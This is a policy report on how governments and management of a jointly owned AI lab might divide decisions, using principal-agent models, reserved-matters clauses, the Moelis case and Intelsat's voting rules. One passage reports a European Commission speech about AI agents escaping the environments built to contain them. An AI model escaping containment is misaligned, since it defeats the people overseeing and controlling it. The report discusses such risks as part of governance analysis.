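# Decisions for governments and decisions for management in a multinational AI lab

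## What a joint AI lab is and which decisions are in dispute

A joint AI lab is a research organization that several governments own and fund together to build advanced AI. The usual argument for one, made in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), is that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but several together can keep some choice over AI. The governments then have to settle which decisions they will make themselves and which they will leave to the managers they hire.

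An invented lab, called the example lab in this report, illustrates the dispute. It has nine member states, a council that meets every 90 days and a budget of $20 billion a year, all round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. The lab's director wants to start a large training run (the computation that produces or further improves an AI model) next week. The processors are free, the data are ready, and her staff have tried the method on smaller models. The council next meets in two months. Two of the nine governments have told her they want to discuss the new model before the run starts, because they fear it will be good at breaking into computer networks. The director and the two governments each think the decision is theirs to make.

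A sixty-day wait harms the lab, though the harm is easy to overstate. If half of the budget goes on computing, the lab spends about $27 million a day on it, or $1.6 billion over sixty days. The processors would still be in use during that time, since the staff always have smaller experiments to run. The loss is the difference in value between those experiments and the big run, plus any ground lost to competitors over the two months, and neither can be calculated from a budget. A wait of this length is not unusual. The average wait for the next meeting is 45 days for a question that comes up at a random moment, and longer if the members insist on seeing papers some weeks ahead.

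In international organizations, the council is the highest authority, and each member government has a seat on it. The director-general, "the director" for short, is the chief executive. A reserved matter is a decision that management may not make without the consent of the owners or member governments. Delegated authority is the power that governments have given the director or staff to make decisions within stated limits.

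The dispute depends on whether starting a training run is a reserved matter. If the founding agreement lists it as one, the director must wait for the council's decision. If the agreement puts her in charge of the research programme, she may start the run, and the two governments can only complain afterwards. The case is more awkward, and probably common, when the drafters never thought about training runs. Then it depends on whether they listed the council's powers and left the rest to the director, or listed the director's powers and left the rest to the council.

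Economists and political scientists describe the same relation more generally, as one between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out on the principal's behalf. The director is the agent of nine governments, which may want different things. She is also the principal of her staff, who know more about the model than she does.

### The points at which someone must say yes

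A government might want a say in more than whether to start a training run. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, begins as a research plan. Staff work out what the model should be good at, how large to make it and what data to use, and they train small versions to predict how a large one will perform. Someone has to approve the model's aim. Most aims will be uncontroversial, but a model meant to automate AI research or find flaws in other people's software may seriously worry several governments.

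Next the lab buys computing power. Processors, buildings and electricity contracts swallow very large sums, and the lab has to commit to them many months before anyone trains on the machines. A yes at this point also limits what comes later, by an amount that is easy to work out. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ of them a second and in practice achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. So 100,000 such processors, running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), perform

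100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A council that approves 100,000 processors and no more has capped the lab's next 90-day run at that figure, whether or not its members realize it. (The cap is a loose one. Newer processors do several times as much, better methods get more out of the same number of operations, and the staff may be able to rent machines elsewhere.)

Pre-training is the long computation that the director wants to start next week. For weeks or months, computers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The director can pause the run on any day after approving it and resume later, because the staff save copies of the weights as they go. But anyone who holds the weights can run the model, so they are worth stealing as soon as the first usable copy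 exists.

After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is not much use for anything else. In post-training, the staff train it further on chosen examples, people's ratings of its answers and tasks whose results a computer can check, until it follows instructions, refuses some of them and works through long jobs without help. At this stage the lab decides partly how the model should behave, including what it should refuse and which of nine countries' laws should determine this. But post-training also adds ability, including much of a model's skill at programming and hence at hacking. A council that voted only on the start of pre-training would vote before that skill existed. The staff can also repeat post-training on the same model every few weeks, so there is no single moment at which to vote.

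Alongside all this, staff and sometimes outside examiners test whether the model can help someone make a weapon or attack a network, and whether its safeguards hold when people try to get round them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes risk assessments before training and before deployment among the protocols that responsible developers might follow. Someone must then judge whether the results are good enough, because test scores alone don't settle that. Containment can also fail before release. In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaping the environments built to hold them, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

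Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the lab, for example to do AI research, before or without any release. It can easily happen without anyone deciding on it. An engineer might connect the new model to her own tools because it works better than the old one. Her colleagues copy her, and a month later the model is writing much of the lab's code. No launch date appears on a council agenda. Yet a model that helps build its successor may matter more than one the public can use. Von der Leyen named self-improving models as a danger in the same speech.

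External deployment means giving people outside the lab access to a model or its weights. If the lab runs the model on its own computers and lets outsiders send it requests, it can monitor how they use it, tighten the safeguards and switch the service off. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and the governments cannot reverse this with a later vote. Unlike a private company, a joint lab may also have to decide whether one of its nine governments can have a copy of the weights for its own ministry of defence. That government could reasonably argue that it is an owner using what it has paid for, but the other eight could as reasonably consider the transfer an external deployment.

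The order of the steps makes decisions difficult for a council. The council commits much of the money before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, and learns most about the model only after the weights exist.

### What "CERN for AI" has meant

People who propose a joint lab often call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but the phrase has referred to very different plans. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, use it for a research centre on one site, backed by a treaty and long-term public money, that no company or single government controls. They complain that the European Commission has applied the name to other things, including a set of research grants and the "gigafactories", which are large computing sites. (The EU opened a call for seven of these in July 2026, according to Euronews'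 *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).) Ho and colleagues instead compare CERN to an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing power and access to models so they could work on reducing risks. They distinguish this from a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or distribute advanced AI. They compare the collaborative to international vaccine partnerships and to the Atomic Development Authority that governments discussed after the Second World War. CERN's own work with the French company Mistral on an AI model for physics, reported in CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, is separate from all these plans.

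The choice of label matters because it usually implies a view of who should be in charge. Hoos and Irgens admire CERN for its autonomy and the trust governments placed in scientists. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) instead uses as its model Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites, and proposes that the United States run the project day to day. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Both proposals are for a joint lab, but they differ on nearly everything the example lab's director and council are arguing over.

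### What governments have started instead

As of early December 2026, no group of governments runs a lab that builds frontier models. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes an open, non-profit research lab starting with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the states plan to add 100 million GPU hours of public computing a year (a GPU hour is one hour's work by one AI processor), equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. On the same assumptions as before, this comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, less than half of the example lab's single 90-day run, and EFAI will have to share it among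 all its projects. Its founders want research "beyond" large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, and are not really trying to compete on computing power.

EFAI is the best current example of the problem because its founders have already begun to divide the powers. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states will pool their computing capacity in a consortium, which will be the lab's shareholder. The lab will hire the researchers, choose the projects and allocate computing among them. An advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs, serving in a personal capacity, will help choose the leadership, the first lines of research and the rules for using public resources. On paper, this leaves a great deal to management. But the founders have not said on what terms the lab will publish its models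 or their weights, and nobody can take weights back once they are published. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

Other joint efforts of 2026 leave model-building to someone else. Nineteen EU states have designed a common state-aid project for AI, and eleven of them will support its direct participants (Income Magazine, *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun*). The United States and nine partners signed a declaration in November on securing AI supply chains (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). France and four other European countries are setting up a centre for AI in defence to share good practice and anticipate advances (The Express Tribune, *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France*, 2026). The leaders of 21 countries, together with the Commission, have called for mandatory testing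 of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

### Speed and political control

The director's first reason for starting the training run next week is competition. An EU envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026), and a council that meets every 90 days would meet four to six times in that period. The training run is also only one of the decisions that might need approval. If the aim, the computing, pre-training, post-training, the test results, internal use and external release each had to wait 45 days for a meeting, one after another, the waiting alone would take 315 days. The staff understand the model and the council members mostly do not, so it is unclear what the governments would add that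 justifies the delay. Good researchers can leave for companies where they don't need approval from nine governments. Forethought limits the partner countries' influence to a small number of decisions, partly to keep the project from being slowed by bureaucracy. If the lab falls far behind, its governments will also have control over models that few people have any reason to use.

The two worried governments fear that the model will be good at hacking, which would expose their own networks. Ho and colleagues point out that accidents and misuse cross borders, so a state cannot protect itself by regulating at home. Von der Leyen warned of hacking on a scale that leaders had never thought possible, and said that heads of the leading AI companies had told the EU it was time to slow down. On this view, a two-month pause for discussion is part of what the governments are paying for. No electorate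 can remove the director, however good a scientist she may be, and deciding which countries get a model that can break into networks is foreign policy in the ordinary sense. If the nine states pay equal shares, the two that object supply about $4.4 billion a year between them, and they may not keep funding a lab that starts such runs without asking.

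## Why governments delegate, and how agents drift from their wishes

The example lab's director knows more about the training run than the nine governments do, and her goals differ slightly from theirs. Economists have built a model around these two differences, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. It shows how much the length of the wait for a meeting matters.

### A model of one decision

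Suppose the governments have to decide how large the run should be. The right size depends on facts such as how the smaller trial models behaved and how well the lab can contain a model that is good at hacking. Before looking into these facts, the council has only a best guess. The variance, s², measures the guess's accuracy as the average squared distance between it and the right size. The loss from a decision is the squared distance between the chosen size and the right size, so an error twice as large does four times the harm.

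A council that decides without knowing the facts, for instance by writing a fixed run size into the founding agreement, should pick its best guess and will lose s² on average. The director knows the facts, but she has a bias b, meaning that she always wants a run that is b larger than the governments would want if they knew what she knows. If the council delegates to her, it therefore loses b², whatever the facts turn out to be. If it instead studies the matter and then decides for itself, it learns a lot but not everything, so it loses the remaining variance, plus the loss from keeping the lab waiting.

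For the example lab, take s² = 9, b = 2, a remaining variance of 1 after review and a delay cost of 0.1 a day. (If one unit of size is 10²⁵ FLOP, the council's guess is typically off by 3 × 10²⁵ and the director overshoots by 2 × 10²⁵, on a run of around 3 × 10²⁶. All these numbers are invented.) The losses are:

- blind decision: 9
- delegation to the director: 2² = 4
- review by the council, after a mean wait of 45 days: 1 + 0.1 × 45 = 5.5
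- review by a committee that meets within 5 days: 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5

On these numbers the council should not decide the matter itself, even though it has no bias and will know most of the facts by the time it votes. Waiting accounts for 4.5 of its total loss of 5.5. Delegation and council review would be equally good if the mean wait were 30 days, as it would be for a council that met every 60 days. Council review would be better than delegation if each day's delay added 0.05 to the loss instead of 0.1, and nobody can say which figure is nearer the truth. The committee's advantage over the director is less sensitive to these assumptions. It holds unless a day's delay adds more than 0.6 or her bias is below about 1.2.

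The committee does this well only if it wants what the council wants and gets honest papers. The director's own staff will write most of those papers, because governments employ few people who could write them. If the papers leave a variance of 4 instead of 1, committee review results in a loss of 4.5, and the governments would do slightly better to let the director decide.

### A ceiling on the director's choice

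The council can also set a ceiling and let the director choose any size below it, which takes no meetings. To find the best ceiling, we measure the right size of the run on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume every value is equally likely. The director again wants a run larger than the right size by b, where b is now below one half.

Call the right size x and the ceiling c. While x + b is below the ceiling, the director picks x + b and the council loses b². When x is above c − b, she would like to go past the ceiling, has to stop at c, and the council loses (c − x)². Averaging over all values of x gives

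loss = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3.

As the ceiling rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The rate is negative for low ceilings and positive for high ones, and it is zero where 1 − c = b. The best ceiling is therefore

c = 1 − b, which leaves a loss of b² − (4/3)b³.

With b = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8 and the council loses about 0.029 on average, compared with 0.040 without a ceiling and 0.083 with a fixed size at the midpoint. The ceiling limits the director whenever the right size is above 0.6, which happens 40 percent of the time. The right size averages 0.8 in those cases, so the ceiling is also the council's best guess for them. As her bias approaches one half, the ceiling falls to the midpoint and always limits her, so she has no discretion left and the council is back to a fixed size.

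A saving of about a quarter is modest, and in the other 60 percent of cases the director still overshoots by the full 0.2. But the council still gains from a ceiling if it overestimates her bias, as long as its estimate is less than twice the true value. If her true bias is 0.1 and the council, suspecting 0.2, sets the ceiling at 0.8, it loses 0.010, the same as with no ceiling.

Bengt Holmström first analysed this problem in 1977 and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. He assumed that the principal would allow one unbroken range of choices, and found that the range should widen as the agent becomes better informed or her preferences move closer to the principal's. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that an unbroken range is the best rule when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Other cases call for different rules. For example, if the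 director must first put effort into learning the facts, the council may do best to forbid the middling size she would choose in ignorance, so that staying ignorant leaves her worse off.

A council also doesn't usually know its director's bias, or even its direction, since she might be more cautious than the governments. Laussel and Long (2019) found that voters who don't know a politician's bias should set a floor as well as a ceiling. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, found that a single ceiling for every type of agent remains best if large errors matter sufficiently more to the principal than small ones. This condition may well hold for a council that fears one disaster more than many small mistakes.

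Laussel and Long also found that the range should widen as the facts become more uncertain. Taken literally, this means governments should give a director the most freedom over the AI models they understand least. But the argument depends on her knowing the facts that the governments lack. With a new kind of model she may be guessing too, and then the governments gain no expertise by giving her more freedom.

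### Nine governments instead of one

So far we have assumed that the council has a single wish. Suppose instead that two of the nine governments want runs 2 units smaller than the council's usual compromise, two want runs 2 units larger, and five are content with the compromise. If the council and the committee both settle on the compromise, then using the earlier numbers, each government loses the following amounts.

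| Who decides | Each of two cautious governments | Each of five in the middle | Each of two bold governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| Director | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Council, 45-day wait | 9.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Committee, 5-day wait | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Disagreement adds the same amount, about 1.8, to the average of every row, so the ranking by average doesn't change. But the governments no longer agree on that ranking. The director gives the bold governments exactly what they want, while the cautious ones would rather have a fixed rule than leave the choice to her. In a vote between the director and the full council, seven governments would choose the director and two would object, which is roughly how the dispute over the example lab began.

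Suppose the governments have delegated the decision, and seven of them come to think that a quick committee would serve them better. If the founding agreement requires unanimity to take a power back, either of the two bold governments can block the change and leave the decision with the director. She can drift far from the governments' wishes as long as one member still supports her. If a two-thirds majority could take the power back, she would need the support of four members to keep it.

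Hawkins, Lake and colleagues argue in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006) that governments are more likely to delegate in the first place as the benefits grow, and less likely as their preferences diverge or as the voting rules depart from the real distribution of power. A lab's voting rules would depart from it if, for example, one state paid for half the computing but had one vote in nine.

*Delegation to International Organizations* (Nielson and Tierney, 2003) discusses two old difficulties in the field, disagreement among principals and the long chain of delegation. Voters elect a parliament, which supports a government, which sends a delegate to the council, which instructs the director, who instructs the staff. If five links each add a bias of 1 in the same direction, the staff end up 5 units from what the voters want. The loss, which is the square of that distance, is 25, compared with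 1 for a single link. Biases in opposite directions cancel, but a science ministry, its delegate and a research director may well lean the same way.

### What counts as drift, and how principals limit it

Hawkins and colleagues count a grant of authority as delegation only if the principal can revoke it. A council could revoke most of the authority it might give a director, but the authority to publish weights fits this definition badly because published weights can't be recalled.

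Agency slack, also called agency drift, takes two forms. An agent shirks when she puts in less effort than she should, and slips when she moves policy toward her own preferences. A director who lets a tedious programme of security tests fall behind is shirking. If she moves the programme's processors to the next big model because she finds that more interesting, she is slipping. Slipping is harder to spot in a lab because everyone is visibly working hard.

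An agent can have freedom to act without drifting from its principal's wishes. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, the leeway a principal deliberately gives an agent over how to reach a goal, from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains once the controls are in place. Their example is the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but had little autonomy because members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results. A lab director with wide formal powers could also have little autonomy if nine ministries kept pressing for the results they wanted.

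The usual controls are screening, reporting, monitoring and sanctions, and each acts on a different part of the model. Screening means choosing an agent who already wants roughly what the principal wants. If the council can find a director with a bias of 1 instead of 2, the loss from delegation falls from 4 to 1. That is smaller than the loss from the five-day committee, and there is no wait. But candidates know what the council hopes to hear and may misstate their preferences.

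Reporting requires the director to tell the council what she is doing and has learned. Monitoring means someone else checks. The council may send inspectors on a schedule or wait for staff or outsiders to complain. Waiting for complaints takes fewer resources, but it works only if people outside the director's office can see the problem and are willing to report it. Reports and inspections reduce the variance left after a review. They also make sanctions possible, because the council can punish only the errors it knows about.

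A sanction changes what the director finds worth doing. Suppose the council learns the right size of the run afterwards and makes the director bear a penalty equal to w times the squared error. She balances the penalty against her own wishes and overshoots by

b / (1 + w)

instead of b. With b = 2 and w = 1, she overshoots by 1, and the council's loss falls from 4 to 1. In practice the penalty will be something crude, such as a smaller budget or a contract that the council doesn't renew. The council must also agree to impose it, and the two bold governments have no reason to punish her for a run they wanted.

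Nielson and Tierney add procedural checks, such as requiring an assessment before the agent may take the next step. Every such control takes time and staff, and Hawkins and colleagues count these resources among the losses from delegation, even when the agent is entirely loyal. A council could use more resources monitoring a director than it would lose by not monitoring her.

### Expertise makes an agent harder to control

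The controls discussed so far do not affect the director's knowledge. *The governor's dilemma* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2020) argues that a governor who works through others has to trade control over them against their competence, and it builds a general theory of indirect rule on that trade-off.

The model can account for a director's mistakes with one more term. If her misjudgments of the facts have variance e, the governments' expected loss from delegating is e + b². An expert who makes no such errors (e = 0) but whose preferences differ from the governments' (b = 2) gives a loss of 4, as before. A career official who wants exactly what the governments want (b = 0) but misreads the evidence (e = 3) gives a loss of 3, so she is the better choice, though she wouldn't be if e were 6. Governments therefore can't rank candidates by expertise alone or by loyalty alone. Experts may well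 have preferences that differ from the governments', since many of the people who best understand how to build frontier models have chosen to spend their lives building them.

Controls can increase the loss from delegation. Suppose approvals and inspections reduce the director's bias from 2 to 1 but drive away some of her best researchers, so that e rises from 0 to 4. The loss then rises from 4 to 5. The lab can also become too dependent on the director. If she could leave with the only team able to run the next model, she would have little to fear from the council, whatever the founding agreement allows it to do.

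### What researchers have found

The best-known test of the theory is Nielson and Tierney's study of the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries. For decades the Bank financed dams, roads and other large works, often with little study of the environmental damage. In the 1980s it backed a highway through the Amazon forest in the Brazilian state of Rondônia. Settlers followed the road, cleared large areas of forest and brought diseases that killed indigenous people. Nielson and Tierney sorted every loan from 1980 to 2000 into one of five categories (traditional, agriculture, finance, social and environment) and checked whether the mix changed when governments demanded reform.

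The World Bank did become greener, according to BYU News' *Study finds World Bank 'greener,' despite critics' claims*, an account from Nielson's own university. The Bank's lending shifted significantly after 1985 and 1992, years in which leaders of the US Congress threatened to withdraw money. Traditional loans made up almost half of the portfolio in 1980. By 1998, social and environmental projects had become the most common types, and environmental projects were 17 percent of the total when the study came out.

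That is decent evidence that principals can steer a large organization by threatening its budget, though it takes years. Nielson compared the process to turning an ocean liner. It is weaker evidence of drift, because he also said that the Bank had long been doing what its members asked. If so, the governments changed their minds and the Bank followed late. The threats also came from the largest shareholder, so they are little guide to how much influence a lab's smaller members would have. And with only two episodes of pressure in twenty years, it is hard to separate their effect from that of campaigners, borrowers and public opinion, which were all changing over the same period.

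Political scientist Tamar Gutner considers principal-agent theory the most promising approach to international organizations, but she questioned how new the study's model was and criticized its methods and data, according to Nielson and Tierney's reply, *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing* (2005). One weakness is that the study's categories record what a loan was for, not what it achieved. A loan for the environment may achieve nothing, and a well-planned dam may do little harm. A lab's council that tracked the share of computing spent on "safety research" would have the same problem, and staff might also learn which label to use.

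Tana Johnson looked instead at who writes the rules. Governments usually protect themselves when they found an organization, for example by keeping vetoes or control of the money. *Organizational Progeny* (2014) combines data on nearly 200 intergovernmental organizations with detailed histories of how some of them began. In a conference paper on the same subject, Johnson (2014) reports that staff of existing organizations helped design about two-thirds of those operating today. In one of her cases, the World Food Programme, staff of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization proposed such a body in 1946, but the United States and the United Kingdom firmly refused. When the staff revived the proposal fourteen years later, the United States embraced it.

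Johnson writes in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations* that organizations that international staff helped design are less likely to give states vetoes and other formal means of control. Her examples include the UN Development Programme and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Johnson and Urpelainen found in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) that staff win influence over an organization's design even when they openly oppose what states prefer.

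The pattern does not prove that staff caused the weaker controls. Governments may invite them mostly where the work is technical, and might have chosen weaker controls there anyway. Staff may also do exactly what members want even when the rules give members no veto. The finding still matters for a joint AI lab, because the people best able to draft its founding agreement are likely to be those who hope to run it. EFAI's advisory committee will help shape some of that lab's rules. The governments can use its advice and still draft the clauses on their own powers themselves.

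Another reason drift is hard to measure is that voting records don't show why a council approves every proposal. It may have lost control of its director, or she may have learned to bring it only what it will approve. Hawkins and colleagues surveyed the research in their volume and found no sign that effective delegation is inherently harder to design among states than within one. They think governments control some international organizations much more tightly than others, as they do domestic agencies.

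### Independence that governments intended

Some of what looks like drift is independence that governments intended. International courts are the clearest case, which Alter discusses in *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power*. States create the courts, appoint the judges and can rewrite the laws that the judges apply, yet they mean the courts to be independent. She cites Giandomenico Majone's idea of a "fiduciary agent", whom a principal makes independent so that others will believe the principal's commitments. A government's promise to obey a court has little credibility if that government can instruct the judge.

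The simple model leaves this out because it treats whatever the council wants on the day as right. Suppose the nine governments agree, in a calm moment, that the lab will release no model until it has passed certain tests. A year later, several of them face elections and want the model out early. If this moves the council 3 units from its earlier judgement, letting it decide produces a loss of 9, even with perfect information and no delay. A stubborn director with a bias of 2 produces a loss of only 4, so the governments would, on reflection, be glad that they could not easily overrule her.

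The argument for independence has limits, and directors have an interest in stretching it. A court applies law that states have written and publishes its reasons, whereas a lab director chooses what to build, spends billions and may show her reasoning to hardly anyone. Independence is easiest to defend for tasks, such as judging whether a model has passed its tests, in which the governments foresaw their own temptation and said so in the founding agreement. A director who wants a larger training run than her council does can't claim that independence merely because she is sure she is right.

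## Reserved-matters lists in joint ventures, Intelsat and Urenco

Companies with several owners face the example lab's problem on a smaller scale, and their lawyers have a standard way of handling it. The owners sign a shareholder agreement, a contract with one another and usually with the company too, and one clause lists the reserved matters. For the example lab, an invented clause of this kind might run:

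> The director shall obtain the written consent of seven member governments before (a) signing any contract worth more than $200 million, unless it forms part of the approved annual plan; (b) giving anyone outside the lab a copy of a model's weights; or (c) admitting a new member. The director shall send each request to every government with supporting papers. A government that does not answer within 30 days counts as having consented.

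Under this clause the director could start her training run next week, because starting a run isn't on the list.

### A reserved-matters clause, phrase by phrase

Requiring "prior written" consent stops the director from acting first and asking later, or from relying on something a minister told her informally. Lawyers often tie the right of consent to a minimum stake. At BRP Group, an American company, a long list of actions needed the founder's prior written approval for as long as he and his affiliates owned at least 10 percent of the shares, according to an opinion from the Delaware Courts. The example lab could similarly suspend the consent rights of a government that stops paying.

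The number of owners who must consent can matter as much as the list itself. Suppose each of the nine governments independently approves 95 percent of the director's requests. Then 63 percent of requests succeed if all nine must consent (0.95⁹), and 99 percent succeed if seven are enough. Governments don't decide independently, since they talk to each other and worry about the same things, but a unanimity rule can still make the council obstructive even when each member approves most requests.

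The $200 million threshold in item (a) is 1 percent of the lab's yearly budget, which should keep ordinary purchases off the council's agenda. Drafters usually count related contracts as one so that a director cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large purchase into several small ones. A fixed sum also covers more contracts as a business grows. If the lab's contracts doubled in size every year, the equivalent of a $30 million contract today would need consent in three years. Setting the threshold as a percentage of the budget mostly solves that problem. Item (b) applies whatever the cost because a monetary threshold would miss acts that are cheap but dangerous, such as copying a model's weights onto a drive.

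The exemption for the annual plan lets the governments argue about purchases once a year instead of over each contract. They make the real decision when they approve the plan, so its level of detail matters a lot. If the plan has a single line for "next large model, $1.5 billion", the director can buy more or less what she likes for that model, but if it names every supplier, she will need consent whenever one fails to deliver and she has to replace it.

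The 30-day limit needs a clear starting point. If the 30 days start only when the papers are complete, a government can stall by asking for one more document. The clause also treats silence as consent. With a threshold of seven out of nine, this means three governments have to object to stop the director, whereas if silence counted as refusal, three governments would stop her just by not replying in time.

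A real clause would also need a remedy for breach, which the invented one lacks. Owners who learn of a planned breach in time can ask a court or an arbitrator to forbid it. After a breach, they can claim damages, dismiss the manager or, under some agreements, force an owner at fault to sell its shares. But a contract with an outsider who didn't know about the limit may well remain binding, and damages would not undo the release of a model's weights. For item (b), the governments would therefore want security measures to prevent and detect unauthorized release, as well as a clause.

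### The Moelis case

In 2014 the American investment banker Ken Moelis took his bank, Moelis & Company, public. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement with him requiring its board to get his written consent before taking eighteen categories of action. These ranged from borrowing and issuing shares to paying dividends and dissolving the company, according to Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Common Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024). Delaware company law, which governs the bank, puts a company's business under the direction of its board unless the law itself or the company's charter provides otherwise. A pension fund that owned shares sued, relying on this rule.

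Laster (2024), the judge in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, agreed with the fund. He found that the eighteen consents together covered virtually everything a board can do, so the directors managed the company only as far as Moelis let them. The company argued that every contract restricts a board. An exclusive supply contract stops it from buying elsewhere, and a loan may penalize it for paying dividends, yet nobody thinks such contracts illegal. The company said that if a court could not say where ordinary contracts end, it had to allow them all. Laster compared this to the old puzzle about the heap of grain. No single grain turns a few grains into a heap, but heaps still exist, and a judge can likewise recognize when restrictions on a board go too far without drawing an exact line.

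The company also argued that Moelis had only vetoes, which left the board free to think and propose. Laster replied that this would make the directors like managers who prepare options for somebody else, and he quoted an older maxim that "the power to review is the power to decide". He did not say how many consents would have been acceptable.

A council could build the same heap at a lab, one reasonable item at a time. Suppose a research project involves ten decisions, about staff, data, computing and so on, and the list catches one decision in fifty. About 82 percent of projects then go ahead without any government's consent (0.98¹⁰). If the list catches one decision in five, only 11 percent do. The governments could truthfully claim to leave four decisions in five to the staff while holding up nearly nine projects in ten. (Real decisions cluster, so some projects would need many consents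 and others none, and the share held up would be somewhat lower.)

The bank offers little evidence that long lists do harm, since it operated under the agreement for nearly ten years before the fund sued. But the board needed consent from Moelis, who was already running the business as chief executive and chairman and could answer the same day, which nine governments can't do. His consent rights also moved power from the board that shareholders elect to the man who managed the company, the opposite direction from a council's.

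Delaware's legislature changed the law less than six months after the ruling. Since 1 August 2024, a company may promise by contract that it will not take certain actions, that it will take them only with someone's consent, or that it or others will act in a specified way (Erlain 2025, *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations*). The new provision applies "notwithstanding" the rule about boards on which Laster relied, according to a later opinion from the Delaware Courts. But under the bill, nobody can enforce against the company a promise that conflicts with its charter, or one that state law would have forbidden even in a charter (Delaware General Assembly, *DE SB313*).

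The company won its appeal on 20 January 2026, but only because the fund had sued too late. The Delaware Supreme Court did not decide whether the consents were valid, and the new law did not apply because it exempted cases already in progress, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* that delay can be a defence when an act is voidable, but not when it is void. To tell which applied, the court asked whether the company could have reached the same result by any lawful route. Laster had already identified one, noting that Moelis could have put most of his rights in the charter, for instance by attaching them to a single special share. The case over BRP Group's agreement ended similarly in May 2026, according to *Stockholders Agreement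 Challenge Ends Like Moelis* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog.

Governments that found a lab by treaty can divide its powers almost as they please, so they need not follow Delaware's rules. Those rules would matter if the governments set up an ordinary company there instead. Laster's practical point applies in both cases. Changing "consent" to "veto" in the founding agreement would give the director no more freedom if the list of reserved matters still covered most of her work.

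### Intelsat's fourteen decisions

In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat under an interim agreement. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that the United States had created by law two years earlier, managed it. Telephone and other carriers owned half of COMSAT's shares and the public owned the other half, and the American president appointed three of its fifteen directors, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

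Article VIII of the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, as published by the UK government in 1966, made COMSAT responsible for designing, building and running the system under the policies and decisions of a committee. Committee members had votes in proportion to their shares, and COMSAT, which held the American seat, had more than half of the votes. Under Article V, the committee had to aim for unanimity and, failing that, decide by a majority of the votes cast. COMSAT could therefore outvote all the other members on ordinary questions, even though the committee supervised it. It could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required other members with at least 8.5 percentage points of the vote.

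Fourteen matters were exceptions, for which the members in favour needed a combined total at least 12.5 points above the largest member's. For four of these, the margin fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not agreed within 60 days, but only on decisions about the first phases of the system.

| Listed decision | Margin after 60 days without agreement |
|---|---|
| Type of satellites and control equipment | 8.5 (for first global coverage) |
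| General standards for earth stations | 12.5 |
| Budgets, by major category | 8.5 (first two phases) |
| Adjustment of the accounts for shared costs | 12.5 |
| Charge for each unit of satellite use | 12.5 |
| Contributions beyond the original estimate | 12.5 |
| Contracts worth more than $500,000 | 8.5 (first two phases) |
| Satellite launches | 8.5 (first two phases) |
| Shares of additional states that sign | 12.5 |
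| Financial terms for states that join later | 12.5 |
| Terms of withdrawal, and removal of members that don't pay | 12.5 |
| Recommending amendments to the operating agreement | 12.5 |
| Rules of procedure | 12.5 |
| COMSAT's pay as manager | 12.5 |

The voting shares explain the margins. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 percent at the start, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because newcomers could take up to 17 percent of the total, which would dilute a 60.1 percent share to 49.9 percent. We use a starting share of 61 percent, which would fall to 50.6 percent and so fits the minimum. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 percent, which leaves 30.5 percent for the Europeans.

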